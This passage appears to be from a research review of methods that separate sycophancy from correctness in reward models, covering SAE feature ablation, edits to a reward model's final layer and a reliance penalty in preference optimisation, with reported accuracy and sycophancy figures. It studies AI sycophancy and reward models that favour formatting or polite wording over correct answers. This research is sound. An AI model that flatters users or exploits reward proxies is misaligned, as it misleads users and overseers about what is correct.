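The 2025 critique of SHIFT objected that researchers kept separating concepts such as gender and profession, and reported no known work on safety-relevant pairs such as sycophancy and correctness in reward models. Nobody appears to have separated sycophancy from correctness in reward models by ablating features since. The closest SHIFT-like ablation is by Sun and colleagues, who set ten formatting features to zero in each reward model. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on comparisons where the wrong answer had the better formatting, and fell by 5.1 points where the correct answer did. In a separate test, adding polite phrases to the wrong answers lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and ablation raised it to 66.0%. They found the features using pairs of responses that differed only in the proxy, and did not test sycophancy. *Preference Instability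 in Reward Models* (2026) also suppresses SAE features, but to stop harmless rewording and similar changes from reversing a preference. Fein and colleagues studied sycophancy using linear directions instead of SAE features, and concluded that it resists this kind of correction. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses SAE features to reduce sycophancy, but in a language model rather than a reward model.

Two other methods reduced sycophancy without ablating features. Liu and colleagues edited the final linear layer of a reward model and used it to train two chat models. Compared with training on the unedited reward model, the sycophancy score fell from 0.08 to 0.04 in Qwen3-4B and from 0.11 to 0.03 in Llama-3.2-3B, while judged quality rose slightly or stayed the same. They had named sycophancy in advance and corrected several attributes together, so the sycophancy correction may not explain the whole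 drop. When they edited the layer using the SAE's own feature directions, average accuracy on three reward-model benchmarks rose by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, compared with 6.0 to 15.7 for their method. Fel and colleagues applied their reliance penalty to direct preference optimisation, which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They report that, with the same preference data, the penalty reduced sycophancy without loss of general capabilities in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In their experiment, the sycophancy came from the overall pattern of the data rather than any single example, and changing only the data or the loss did not prevent it.
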